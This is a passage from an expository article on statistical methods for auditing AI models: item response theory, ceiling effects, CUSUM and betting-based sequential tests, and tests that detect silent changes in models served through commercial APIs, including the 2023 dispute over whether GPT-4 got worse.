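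The model also lets an auditor compare rounds that used different questions, provided their difficulties are known. As in Fisher's exact test, the auditor conditions on the combined total t. If ability has changed by δ, the chance of y right answers in the new round is proportional to

$$G_{\text{old}}(t-y)\;G_{\text{new}}(y)\;e^{\delta y}$$

When all questions are equally hard, this reduces to Fisher's test. *IRT-Based Measurement of Short-Term Changes of Ability* (Fischer and Gittler, 2011) uses exact UMP unbiased tests of this kind to check whether individuals' abilities have changed, with data on the supposed benefits of listening to Mozart. For AI models, an auditor would have to estimate each question's difficulty from other models' answers, and errors in those estimates could cause false alarms.

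Real questions also differ in discrimination, which is how steeply the chance of success rises with ability. A badly worded question may be almost as hard for a strong model as for a weak one. The two-parameter model gives each question a discrimination $d_j$ and replaces $a-b_j$ with $d_j(a-b_j)$. Liu, Han and Johnson (2018), in *The UMP Exact Test and the Confidence Interval for Person Parameters*, show that the best summary is then the weighted score

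$$\sum_j d_j x_j,$$

where $x_j$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

A test based on the plain total is still valid. *Recognize the Value of the Sum Score, Psychometrics' Greatest Accomplishment* (Sijtsma, Ellis and Borsboom, 2024) describes a 1988 proof by Grayson that the total has a monotone likelihood ratio whenever the questions measure one ability, the answers are independent given that ability, and no question becomes harder as ability rises. A cutoff on the total is then the best rule for anyone who sees only the total, but someone who sees the separate answers and knows the weights can do better.

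The weighted test's advantage over the plain total depends on how widely the discriminations vary. Suppose half the questions have a discrimination of 1.5, half have 0.5, and the model has the same chance of success on all of them. For small shifts, using the plain total loses as much power as dropping 20% of the questions, so where the weighted test has 85% power, the plain one has about 77%. That loss is small enough to accept for a score that people can understand, especially as the weights are uncertain.

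Language models may not meet even Grayson's weaker conditions. *Beyond the Mean* found that a new version of a model was better at law and worse at physics, which a single ability can't explain. Ligtvoet (2025), in *Inferences of associated latent variables by the observable test scores*, proves that the total score still supports weaker conclusions when a test measures several abilities that tend to rise together. This result doesn't cover an update that improves one ability and worsens another, so the auditor should test the subjects separately.

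*Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes a way to check whether success on a question rises with ability. The tester ranks several models by ability, asks each one the question many times, and fits success rates to the results under the restriction that a higher-ranked model never has a lower rate. If the results are far more likely without that restriction, stronger models probably do worse on the question, perhaps because its answer key is wrong. The check requires many answers, and Wang warns that when answers are very random, a tester can't reliably attribute a poor fit to individual questions.

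Keller and colleagues use related models that treat the difficulties as random draws from a distribution. These models gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averages did, but required extra assumptions. They also found that on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the AI models.

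### Near the ceiling

Once a model gets nearly everything right, its score has little room to rise. Sijtsma and colleagues note that the curve linking ability to expected score is typically almost straight in the middle and bends at the ends. The table shows the effect of the same half-unit gain in ability on the Rasch scale, using 400 equally hard questions and the exact one-sided test at the 5% level.

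| Score before | Score after | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 62% | over 99.9% |
| 70% | 79% | 99.7% |
| 95% | 96.9% | 53% |
| 99% | 99.4% | 9% |

The test stays valid when scores are near the ceiling, but it loses nearly all its power. At a baseline of 99%, it can detect a significant rise only if the model makes no mistakes. A safety evaluator who finds no significant rise therefore learns almost nothing about whether the model's ability has grown.

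Wrong answer keys can lower a test's ceiling. If 5% of the keys are wrong, a perfect model will score about 95%, and scores will seem to stop improving there. The remedy for a ceiling is harder questions, ideally ones that the old model gets right about half the time, since these are the most informative under the Rasch model. Capability indices use the same theory to put easy and hard tests on one scale.

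Harder questions don't make a small test precise. Wang points out that solving one famous open problem would be convincing by itself, but a long and expensive agent task normally yields only a single right or wrong mark. Once models solve some tasks and fail others, the test needs as many tasks as it would if they were easier.

### When the measuring conditions change

All the problems so far have a statistical remedy. After a change in the prompt, tools or grader, though, more questions only make a false result more likely. Suppose a new grader is slightly more lenient and adds one point to the score of an unchanged model. With a known baseline of 70% and a one-sided test of size 5%, the chance of announcing a jump is:

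| Questions | Chance of announcing a jump |
|---|---|
| 400 | 11% |
| 4,000 | 40% |
| 40,000 | over 99% |

The best control is to rerun the old model alongside the new one, with the same prompt, tools, grader and hardware. Suppose the old model scored 70% last year. In today's set-up, it scores 74% and the new model scores 77%. Of the seven-point rise from 70% to 77%, four points came from the set-up and three from the model. The auditor can then apply the McNemar test to today's two runs.

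Matching the hardware and software matters because even changes that in theory should have no effect can shift scores. Kübler and colleagues cite work by Yuan and colleagues in which such changes moved the accuracy of reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before answering, by up to 9%.

A rerun removes only the effects that both models share. Claude Opus 4.1 did worse with the scaffold that greatly helped Opus 4.5, so a comparison in one scaffold may not hold in another. If both set-ups are still available, the auditor can run both models in each and check whether the gap between the models' scores stays the same.

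When the provider has withdrawn the old model, the auditor can still regrade its saved answers if only the grader has changed. To detect other changes, the auditor can keep a copy of an openly available model and run it in every evaluation as a reference. Its weights never change, so if its score moves by more than chance would explain, something in the set-up has changed.

Wang counts prompt formatting and the method of extracting answers among the sources of noise. An auditor can measure this noise by trying several formats and methods. Averaging over five prompt formats makes the result less dependent on any one of them. But answers obtained with the same format form a group, just like questions about the same passage, so for a claim about prompts in general the sample size is five, however many questions the model answers in each format.

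Leaked questions need a different control. If a benchmark's questions and answers are in the new model's training data, rerunning the old model won't reveal the leak, because only the new model benefits from it. Evaluators can instead keep questions secret. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a scheme announced in July 2026 in which NIST tests models on data that developers can't see.

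An auditor who has both public and secret questions can give both sets to the old and new models. If the new model leads by eight points on the public questions and by one on secret questions of similar difficulty, most of its apparent gain probably comes from leaked answers. The secret questions don't stay secret forever. When a model runs on its developer's servers, every test sends the questions there, so the auditor needs either a promise that the developer won't keep them or a supply of new ones.

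## How should scores be tested when they arrive continuously?

Suppose an auditor asks a deployed model 400 fresh questions every week and tests at the 5% level whether its score has risen above a known baseline of 70%. Even if the model never changes, the auditor has a 93% chance ($1 - 0.95^{52}$) of reporting at least one rise within a year.

Pooling all the answers so far slows the build-up of false alarms, because successive totals share most of their answers, but doesn't stop it. A weekly two-sided 5% test on the running total has about a 32% chance of giving at least one false alarm in the first 50 weeks, and that chance keeps rising. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that someone who checks a p-value continuously is certain to reject a true null hypothesis eventually.

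The auditor could make each weekly test stricter. A false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per week keeps the yearly risk of a false alarm at 5%, but this raises the cutoff to 77.1% and lowers the power against a true score of 76% to about 30% a week. The auditor would then need 3.3 weeks on average, or about 1,320 questions, to detect the rise. Much of that delay is avoidable, because each weekly test ignores all earlier answers, so three fairly high scores in a row count for no more than one.

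Monitoring has no natural end, which makes size and power awkward goals. Any rule that detects a shift quickly, however late the shift comes, will eventually raise a false alarm. Statisticians therefore limit how often false alarms happen by fixing the average number of observations before one occurs, known as the average run length. They then look for the rule with the shortest detection delay.

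### Page's cumulative sum

The statistician E. S. Page proposed such a rule in 1954, the cumulative sum or CUSUM. It uses the likelihood ratio from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, one answer at a time. Suppose the baseline is 0.70 and the auditor wants to detect a rise to 0.76. Each answer contributes the logarithm of its probability after the rise divided by its probability before:

- a right answer adds ln(0.76/0.70) = 0.082
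- a wrong answer subtracts 0.223, because ln(0.24/0.30) = −0.223

The sum starts at zero, and whenever it would become negative, the auditor resets it to zero. If ℓₙ is the contribution of answer n, then

$$W_n = \max(0,\; W_{n-1} + \ell_n),$$

and the auditor raises an alarm when W reaches a chosen level h. The first eight answers might go like this:

| Answer | right | right | wrong | right | right | right | right | wrong |
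|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.11 |

While the model stays at 70%, the contributions average −0.0094 per question, so the sum keeps returning to zero. If the model rises to 76%, they average +0.0089 and the sum climbs.

Resetting the sum to zero prevents a long stable period from delaying detection. Without the reset, 10,000 questions at the baseline would lower the sum to about −94, and after a real jump the model would have to answer more than 10,000 further questions to bring it back to zero. With the reset, W equals the largest total over all possible starting points, so it measures the evidence for a jump at whichever past date best fits the answers. When the alarm sounds, the last time the sum was at zero is also an estimate of when the jump happened.

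With an alarm level of 5, dividing 5 by 0.0089 gives a delay of roughly 560 questions. That is somewhat too long, because the reset cancels some of the bad luck early in the climb. Better approximations are

$$\text{delay} \approx \frac{h - 1 + e^{-h}}{0.0089}, \qquad \text{average run length} \approx \frac{e^{h} - h - 1}{0.0094},$$

which give about 450 and 15,000 questions. The sum moves in steps and so overshoots both the alarm level and zero a little. Allowing for that raises the figures to about 460 and 17,000. At 400 questions a week, the auditor would get a false alarm about every ten months and detect a six-point jump in little more than a week.

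Raising the alarm level from 5 to 7 makes false alarms nearly eight times rarer and delays detection by only about 220 questions. If the auditor sets the level so that false alarms are as rare as with the strict weekly test, the CUSUM detects the rise after about 810 questions instead of 1,320.

### What Lorden and Moustakides proved

No rule with a given average run length has the shortest average delay for every possible date of the shift, as Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024) explain in *Beyond boundaries*, a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work. In 1971 Lorden therefore proposed judging each rule by its worst case, which is the average delay for the least favourable date of the shift and the least favourable answers before it. For the CUSUM, the worst case is a shift that comes when the sum is at zero.

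Lorden proved that if the average run length must be at least γ, no rule can have a worst-case delay much below

$$\frac{\ln \gamma}{I},$$

where I is the average contribution per answer after the shift, here 0.0089. The CUSUM reaches this limit as γ grows. In 1986 George Moustakides proved a stronger result. For every γ, however small, the CUSUM has the shortest possible worst-case delay if the auditor sets the alarm level to give an average run length of exactly γ.

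In his proof, Lorden turns a test that runs only once into a monitoring rule. The test rejects when the likelihood ratio reaches 1/α, which happens with probability at most α if nothing ever changes. The rule starts a new copy of this test at every question and raises an alarm as soon as any copy rejects. Lorden showed that the rule's average run length is at least 1/α and that its average delay is no longer than a single copy's. The CUSUM is this rule with h = ln(1/α).

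For an alarm level of 5, this guarantees an average run length of only $e^5$, or 148 questions. The actual average is much longer, at 17,000 questions, because neighbouring copies use nearly the same answers and tend to reject together. An auditor who relied on the guarantee alone to get 17,000 would have to raise the level to 9.7, which would roughly double the delay to nearly 1,000 questions.

The optimality proofs assume that the answers are independent, that the auditor knows the probabilities before and after the shift, and that the shift is sudden and permanent. Violating either of the first two assumptions can make false alarms much more frequent. If the true baseline is 71% instead of 70%, a false alarm occurs about every 6,500 questions instead of every 17,000. If the questions come in passages of five with the correlation of 0.3 used earlier, one occurs roughly every 2,000. *State-of-the-Art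 in Sequential Change-Point Detection* (2011) adds that the average run length may not be a suitable measure of false alarms when the data are dependent.

The worst-case criterion is also debatable, since few auditors expect the shift to come at the least favourable moment. The main alternative to the CUSUM is the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, which adds up the likelihood ratios for all possible starting points instead of taking the largest. *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (2009) explains that the CUSUM is optimal for Lorden's worst case, while Shiryaev–Roberts is optimal for the average delay when the shift comes after a long time. A deployed model may run unchanged for months, so the second criterion seems at least as natural. Both procedures come close to Lorden's limit when false alarms are rare, so the choice between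 them matters less than getting the baseline right.

*Quickest Change Detection with Cost-Constrained Experiment Design* (Lubenia and Banerjee, 2025) extends the theory to tests that differ in cost. The monitor starts with the expensive, more informative test, switches to the cheap one when the sum falls below zero, and switches back when the sum has recovered or after a set number of cheap tests. The detection delay stays within a constant of the delay from using the expensive test alone. An auditor could use this method to reserve costly agent tasks for times when multiple-choice scores look suspicious, provided that any real shift would show up in both kinds of score.

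### When the size of the shift is unknown

An auditor rarely knows in advance that a model's score will jump to exactly 76%. A CUSUM still needs a target score, because the target sets how much each answer adds to or subtracts from the running total. A single test with a fixed number of questions didn't need one, because the same cutoff was best against every higher score. The table gives average delays, in questions, for three CUSUMs with the same average run length of about 17,000.

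| Target of the CUSUM | True rise to 72% | True rise to 76% | True rise to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72% | 2,200 | 590 | 340 |
| 76% | 2,900 | 460 | 220 |
| 80% | 4,000 | 530 | 200 |

Each CUSUM is fastest at detecting a rise to its own target. Choosing the wrong target delays detection modestly for large jumps and seriously for small ones. The CUSUM with a target of 76% climbs steadily only if the model gets more than about 73.1% of questions right, so it detects a rise from 70% to 72% only when a lucky run of correct answers carries the sum to the alarm level.

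One remedy is the generalised likelihood ratio. After each answer, the auditor searches over every possible starting point and every possible new score p, and uses the combination that fits best:

$$\max_{k}\ \max_{p}\ \sum_{i=k}^{n} \ln\frac{P_p(x_i)}{P_{p_0}(x_i)}$$

Lorden proved that for a suitable alarm level, this also approaches the shortest possible delay as false alarms become rare, whatever the size of the shift. But Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) note in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* that the auditor generally can't update this statistic from its previous value, so the computation grows with the length of the record unless the search covers only a recent window. This is manageable for 400 right-or-wrong answers a week, but can be a burden for richer data.

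The other usual remedy is a mixture, which averages the likelihood ratios for several possible sizes of shift. For example, an auditor could spread the weight over 72%, 76% and 80%, and would detect any of the three reasonably well.

In theory, the penalty for not knowing the size of a shift vanishes as false alarms become extremely rare, but it can be large at realistic settings. Lee and Xie (2026), in *Quickest Change-point Detection in Generalized Linear Models with Variational Estimation*, tested a CUSUM that estimates the new state from the last 32 observations. They used simulated counts and an average run length of 1,000. With one unknown quantity, the average delay for the strongest shift was 49 observations, compared with 44 for a CUSUM that knew the shift in advance. For the weakest shift, the delays were 155 and 114 with one unknown quantity, and 205 and 113 with two. A mixture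 rule averaged 162 and 192 in those two weakest-shift cases, slightly slower than the estimating CUSUM in the first and faster in the second.

Even the weakest shift in those simulations gave about twice as much information per observation as a rise in score from 70% to 76% gives per question. The penalty could therefore be even larger for an auditor of capability scores, unless false alarms are much rarer than in the simulations.

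### Jumps and drops together

A CUSUM that detects rises can't detect drops, because a falling score holds it at zero. The usual solution is to run a second sum for drops alongside it. To detect a fall from 70% to 64%, the second sum adds 0.182 for each wrong answer and subtracts 0.090 for each right one. With an alarm level of 5, it averages about 20,000 questions between false alarms and takes about 500 to detect the fall.

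The auditor now gets false alarms from both sums, and their rates add up:

$$\frac{1}{\text{run length of the pair}} = \frac{1}{17{,}000} + \frac{1}{20{,}000}$$

The pair therefore has an average run length of about 9,200 questions. The formula is exact here because whenever one sum reaches its alarm level, the other is at zero. To get back to about 17,000 while watching both directions, the auditor has to raise both levels by a little over half a point, which adds about 70 questions, or roughly 15%, to each delay. *Signed Sequential Rank Shiryaev-Roberts Schemes* (2019) handles the same problem by setting each one-sided limit for twice the intended run length and then adjusting it by simulation.

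Less is known about whether the CUSUM pair is optimal. In *Detection of two-sided alternatives in a Brownian Motion model*, Hadjiliadis and Poor (2007) studied it for data that arrive as a continuous, normally distributed signal, with one known size of rise and one known size of fall. They judged each pair by its worst-case delay in either direction and proved that exactly one pair of alarm levels is best. The levels are equal if the two shifts are equally large; otherwise, the larger shift gets the higher level because it is easier to detect. But this result compares CUSUM pairs only with each other. Among all possible rules, the pair is known to be optimal only in the limit as false alarms become rare, which is weaker than what Moustakides proved for one direction.

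### Betting against the null hypothesis

A different approach keeps the false-alarm probability at or below 5%, as an ordinary test does, but lets the auditor check the results after every answer and stop at any time. It is easiest to understand as gambling.

A bettor starts with £1 and bets against the hypothesis that the model gets at most 70% of questions right. Each right answer multiplies the bettor's money by 0.76/0.70, or about 1.086, and each wrong answer multiplies it by 0.24/0.30, or 0.8. If the true score is exactly 70%, the bet is fair, because the average multiplier is

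$$0.70 \times \frac{0.76}{0.70} + 0.30 \times \frac{0.24}{0.30} = 0.76 + 0.24 = 1.$$

If the true score is lower, the bettor loses on average. Growing rich is therefore evidence against the hypothesis.

Statisticians call the bettor's wealth an e-process if its average is at most 1 under the null hypothesis, whatever rule the bettor uses for when to stop. Ville's inequality, from 1939, then says that

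$$P(\text{wealth ever reaches } 1/\alpha) \le \alpha.$$

To see why, suppose the bettor starts with £1 and plans to stop on reaching £20. If that happened more than 5% of the time under the null hypothesis, the average wealth at stopping would be more than £1 (5% of £20), and the bets would have been better than fair. So an auditor who rejects when the wealth reaches £20 has a false-alarm probability of at most 5%, however often they check.

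Being able to stop early reduces the test's power. If the true score is 76%, the wealth reaches £20 within 400 questions about 72% of the time, while the fixed test on 400 questions has 85% power. To match that power, the betting test must allow up to 560 questions, but it stops as soon as the wealth reaches £20, so it uses only about 300 on average. When the model hasn't changed, the wealth rarely reaches £20, so the auditor will nearly always ask all 560.

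An auditor who is also willing to stop early and conclude that there was no rise can use fewer questions whether or not the score has risen. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from the 1940s, stops when the likelihood ratio is high enough or low enough. With a 5% false-alarm rate and 85% power, it needs about 240 questions on average if the score has risen to 76% and about 170 if it is still 70%. Bartroff and Tartakovsky recount the proof by Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz that no test with the same error rates needs fewer on average in either case. Like the Neyman–Pearson lemma, this result applies to two fixed values. For rises of unknown size, *Locally Most Powerful Sequential Tests of a Simple Hypothesis vs. One-Sided Alternatives* (Novikov and Novikov, 2010) describes the sequential test that is best against very small ones.

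A bettor can also bet on the wrong size of shift. If the model has risen only to 72%, someone betting on 76% may never reach £20, because in the long run the wrong answers shrink the money faster than the right answers grow it. The bettor can avoid this by adjusting each bet to the earlier answers, and the bets remain fair as long as each is fixed before the next answer is seen. Richter and colleagues train a neural network on past results to choose the bets, and prove that if it learns well enough, the test will eventually detect any shift larger than their tolerance.

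Fair bets require the chance of a right answer to be at most 70% given everything seen so far. Dependent answers can meet this condition, but questions that share a passage break it. With a correlation of 0.3, one right answer raises the chance of another on the same passage to 79%, so the auditor can profit even if the model hasn't changed. Betting once per passage fixes this, provided the passages are a random draw. If x is the share of the passage's questions that the model gets right, the multiplier 1 + 0.286(x − 0.70) is fair however strongly the answers within the passage are related.

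### One test or endless monitoring

A test that is valid at any time can be very slow to detect a change. During a quiet year of 20,800 questions, the bettor's £1 would shrink to almost nothing, and after a jump to 76% it would take more than another year to grow to £20. The CUSUM avoids this by discarding old losses, but it then can't keep the 5% limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm. It will eventually raise one, and the auditor can control only how often false alarms occur.

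Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022) combine the two ideas in *E-detectors*. Their method works as if a new bettor arrived with £1 at every question and every bettor kept betting. The auditor raises an alarm when the bettors' total wealth reaches £1/α. If nothing has changed, the bets are fair, so the average total at the alarm can't exceed the average amount brought in, which is £1 per question. The total therefore takes at least 1,000 questions on average to reach £1,000. This guarantees an average run length of at least 1/α without assuming that the data are independent or follow a particular distribution.

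Shin and colleagues tried the method on the points difference in each game the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team played over eight seasons. They assumed only that no game would end with a margin above 80 points, and set the average run length to at least 1,000 games. The method detected an improvement during the 2014–15 season, the first after LeBron James returned. An average of several e-detectors is also an e-detector, so an auditor who doesn't know the size of the shift can combine several sets of bets here too.

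The choice of method depends on the consequences of a false alarm. A regulator who wants to decide once whether a model still matches its certified version, and may have to defend that decision in court, needs a limit on the probability of ever raising a false alarm. A customer who watches a service for years and can easily recheck any alarm is better off with a CUSUM or an e-detector.

### Audits that choose their own questions

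Human testers often choose their next question based on earlier failures, and stop when they are satisfied. They may check only 10 to 50 cases. Such a sample can't be used to estimate θ, because the tester has deliberately looked for hard questions. Zhou and colleagues work out what it can be used to test.

The audit uses two null hypotheses. The first is that the model has no weak spot, meaning that its accuracy is at least some threshold q in every group of cases that makes up, say, 5% or more of its use. The second is that the auditor finds a weak spot within the first m cases and keeps sampling from weak spots after that. Rejecting the first shows that the model has a weak spot, while rejecting the second means that it has passed this particular audit.

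The auditor bets against both hypotheses and stops when the wealth from either bet reaches 1/α. Running two tests requires no correction, because the two hypotheses can't both be true. However, the second test can't begin before case m. Zhou and colleagues prove that any earlier test would have no more power than its false-alarm rate, because a search that has found nothing so far might still succeed in time.

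The auditor may need a while to find a weak spot, so some versions of the test divide the starting £1 among bets that begin at different cases. Because the total stake stays at £1, the 5% limit holds for the whole audit. An e-detector instead adds £1 for every new bettor, so it can guarantee only a low rate of false alarms.

In simulations with science questions, the best version combined these staggered starts with bets that adapted to earlier results. An auditor who knew the weak spot from the start could expose it in as few as 15 to 25 cases. Zhou and colleagues also audited a system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across categories. The automated auditor wasn't given the categories but learned to sample mostly from those with low accuracy.

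A model can also pass because the auditor searched badly. In the simulations, auditors who followed a fixed sampling plan often passed models that had a weak spot. Those verdicts were statistically correct, since the searches had failed, but a customer could easily mistake them for evidence that the model was sound. Zhou and colleagues prove that passing shows that a model has no weak spots only if the auditor would eventually find any that exist, and then only as m becomes large.

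## What has monitoring of deployed models found?

Outsiders who monitor deployed models have found that the system offered under a fixed name often changes without notice. Their tests are mostly inexpensive to run and very sensitive, but don't show whether a model has improved or declined. Anthropic has twice published accounts of quality drops that its own evaluations did not detect.

### The dispute over ChatGPT in 2023

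*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime from composite numbers fell from 84% to 51%, and the share of its programs that ran and passed their tests fell from 52% to 10%. Many users already suspected that OpenAI had made the model worse, and these figures seemed to confirm this.

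Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that the model's behaviour had changed, but that there was no evidence that it had become less capable. In June, GPT-4 had started putting formatting marks around its programs, and the grader tried to run the marks as code. When Chen and colleagues later removed the extra text, GPT-4's score rose from 52% to 70%.

GPT-4 went from passing 26 of 50 programming problems to passing 5. Even with so few problems, that fall gives a one-sided McNemar p-value of at most 0.0001, regardless of which answers changed. The test would have correctly detected the lower score, but it would have been badly misleading about GPT-4's ability to program. A rise in score can mislead just as easily. On questions that GPT-4 answered through a separate software agent, its score rose from 1% to 38%, partly because the agent couldn't read the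 format of the March version's answers.

The results on prime numbers are harder to interpret. The first version of the study tested only primes, and Narayanan and Kapoor found that GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime" in March and "composite" in June. They added 500 composites with no factor below 30 and concluded that the March and June versions of GPT-4 were equally bad. But the revised study mixed primes with randomly chosen composites, and the March version of GPT-4 still scored 84%.

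Both results can be right. About four fifths of the composites in the study's range are divisible by 2, 3 or 5. A model that checks for small factors and otherwise answers "prime" would score about 91% on the revised test, but 50% on a mixture of primes and the composites in the reply. So the March version probably did some useful checking. The June version mostly skipped it, and its answers averaged 4 characters, down from 638 in March, despite an instruction to think step by step. The scores can't show whether it could still have done the checking with a different prompt.

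### Betting on a change in behaviour

Richter and colleagues designed their test for repeated checks of a model. The auditor sends each prompt to the baseline model and the current one, and a scoring program marks both answers from 0 to 1, for toxicity for example. The test is based on an e-process. If the marks are b for the baseline model and b′ for the current one, each prompt multiplies the bettor's money by

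$$\frac{1+\phi(b)-\phi(b')}{e^{\varepsilon}},$$

where ε is the tolerance and φ is a function that a neural network learns from earlier answers. Its values must lie between −½ and ½.

Richter and colleagues gradually removed the safety training from three small models. For Llama 3, the test detected even the least altered versions almost 80% of the time within 2,000 prompts, and it needed only hundreds of prompts to detect larger changes. When they compared each model with itself, the false-alarm rate stayed below 5%. They ran only 24 of these comparisons per model, but the mathematics of the bets guarantees the 5% limit anyway.

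The tolerance is measured as a "neural net distance" rather than in score points. This distance is the largest difference between the two models' average values of φ, across all allowed choices of φ. Few auditors would know what distance to accept, so Richter and colleagues based the tolerance on a measured example. In a toxicity audit, they used 0.0038, the distance between Llama 3 and the same model with different sampling settings.

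For right-or-wrong marks, the distance is easier to interpret. If φ can come close to −½ and ½, the distance is almost exactly the change in θ, so a tolerance of three points means an ε of about 0.03. But the bettor's money is divided by $e^{\varepsilon}$ on every question, even when the answer hasn't changed. Suppose 8% of answers flip from wrong to right and 2% flip the other way. The score has risen by six points, twice the tolerance, yet even the best bets lose about 1% per question in the long run. If 10% of answers flip in total, the money grows only if the score moves by more than about seven points. The proof that the test eventually detects a shift assumes that the network can find bets that make the money grow, so an auditor should choose a tolerance well below the smallest shift that matters.

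The test also doesn't distinguish declines from improvements that a developer would welcome. Richter and colleagues used it to compare Llama 3 with Aya-23, a model that translates much better, and it raised an alarm in nearly all of 32 runs after only 100 samples.

### Tests for any change in output

A more general null hypothesis is that the current model produces every possible answer with the same probability as before. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, test it by measuring how similar answers to the same prompt are. They count the positions at which two answers have the same token, which is a word or part of a word, and compute

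distance = average similarity within the old answers + average similarity within the new answers − 2 × average similarity between old and new

If nothing has changed, old answers resemble new ones as much as they resemble each other, so the distance between the two sets is close to zero. A permutation test estimates how large a distance chance alone would produce.

With 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77% against changes such as compression and hidden watermarks. Gao and colleagues then used it in summer 2024 to check 31 endpoints, the addresses where companies serve models to customers, for four of Meta's Llama models. The test flagged 11 as different from the versions Meta had released. With a false-positive rate of 5%, it would flag only one or two by chance. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

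A provider may send only some requests to a cheaper model, which makes the change harder to detect. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, increase statistical power by asking 100 prompts once each instead of ten prompts ten times. They rank each answer among 100 answers from a trusted local copy, and if the models match, every rank is equally likely. They averaged the power over every possible share of diverted requests, from none to all. Their test's average power was 39% against a 4-bit version of Google's Gemma model, compared with 21% for Gao and colleagues' test. The two tests had almost the same power against a 4-bit Llama model, and neither could reliably detect 8-bit versions of Gemma.

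Some providers also reveal the probabilities from which a model picks its next token. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x", asked for one token, and compared the average logarithms of these probabilities over time. The method can detect a single step of further training. They monitored 189 endpoints hourly for over four months and found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year.

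Nobody knows how many of the 37 detected changes were real. An hourly test at the 5% level would have produced more than 200 false alarms a day across the 189 endpoints, so Chauvin and colleagues instead required a change to be 12 standard deviations above an endpoint's recent average. This threshold is a sensible precaution but has no calculated false-alarm rate. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two didn't answer and two declined to give details, though one of those two said it makes changes regularly.

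### Where a test is most sensitive

Only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach reveal probabilities. For the rest, several of the same researchers developed a method that uses "border inputs", prompts for which two tokens are almost equally likely to come next (*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*).

The reason for choosing such prompts comes from Fisher information, which measures how much one observation reveals about an unknown quantity. A model gives each possible token a raw score. Let g be the gap between the top two scores and τ the temperature. If only these two tokens matter, the model picks the first with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-g/\tau})$, and the Fisher information about g in one answer is

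$$I = \frac{p(1-p)}{\tau^2}.$$

For a small shift δ in the gap, the best test with n answers has power of about

$$1-\Phi\!\left(z_\alpha-\delta\sqrt{nI}\right).$$

At a temperature of 0.1, the information I is 25 at an exact tie, and an auditor needs about 100 answers to detect a shift of 0.05 in the gap 80% of the time. If the gap starts at 1, I is about 0.0045 and the auditor needs roughly half a million answers. As the temperature approaches zero, the information grows without limit at a tie and falls to zero everywhere else.

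Rounding and small fluctuations in the computation create many near-ties in practice, although exact ties almost never happen in theory. The auditor finds near-ties by sending random one-token prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeping the prompts whose answers differ. About three quarters of 131 commercial endpoints had at least one such prompt. In 23 days of monitoring 53 endpoints, the method found eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from the provider Together AI, which had replaced a Mistral model with an entirely different one.

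The savings are large. These are the costs of checking one endpoint every hour for a year at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1:

| What the auditor compares | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | $332 |
| 50-token answers (Gao and colleagues) | $146 |
| First tokens on border inputs | $2.20 |
| Probabilities of the first token | $0.14 |

### What an alarm says about capability

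If the probabilities of a model's answers to a set of questions don't change, its expected score on them doesn't either. The expected score can also stay the same when those probabilities change, because many changes in output don't affect ability.

Zhu and colleagues found that one provider's copy of a Mistral model left out the space at the start of each answer. Gao and colleagues' test flagged that copy every time, but only 21% of the time after Zhu and colleagues restored the space. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, traced one alarm to a provider that had moved a model to different hardware after a machine failed. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, used only 250 requests to check whether a reseller provides the model it advertises, but found that a changed setting can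 trigger their test even when the model is the same.

An alarm also doesn't show whether scores rose or fell. The distance between old and new answers stays the same if the auditor swaps them, so an improvement and an equally large decline can give identical results. The prompt doesn't show which skill changed either. Gao and colleagues trained a model further on computer code and detected the change from how it continued Wikipedia articles. This is convenient for monitoring because the auditor doesn't have to guess what will change, but the alarm gives almost no information about programming ability.

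The absence of an alarm is also weak evidence. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applies Gao and colleagues' test to unofficial resellers, warns that a pass doesn't certify that a reseller is honest, because the test covers only the sampled answers. Tests of the first token can miss changes that appear later in an answer, such as a limit on its length.

### An alarm first, then a test of scores

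An auditor can run a cheap test for any change every hour or day, and a more expensive test of scores only when the first raises an alarm. For the second test, the auditor gives the current model a fixed set of questions and applies McNemar's test to the answers that flipped between right and wrong. Chauvin and colleagues recommend using their alarms in roughly this way, to trigger fuller investigations.

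Suppose a customer expects 10% of answers to flip and wants an 80% chance of detecting a two-point shift in either direction at a 5% significance level. McNemar's test then needs about 1,960 questions. Running it every week would take about 102,000 questions a year and produce an average of 2.6 false verdicts a year even if the model never changed. Running it only after an alarm, with an average of 0.86 alarms a year, would take about 1,700 questions a year and produce about 0.04 false verdicts a year even if every alarm were harmless.

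The customer has to save the old model's answers in advance, because that model may no longer be available when an alarm occurs. The second test must exclude the answers that triggered the alarm, and its result is "up", "down" or "undecided". Before dismissing an alarm as harmless, the customer should also run an equivalence test.

This design can only detect shifts that trigger the first test, and some take a while to do so. Leshin and colleagues' monitor detected most changes at its next hourly check, but took 18 checks to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. Other shifts may never trigger the first test. A customer can check for these by also running the score test a few times a year without waiting for an alarm, though this will produce a few more false verdicts.

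### Drops that a developer's evaluations missed

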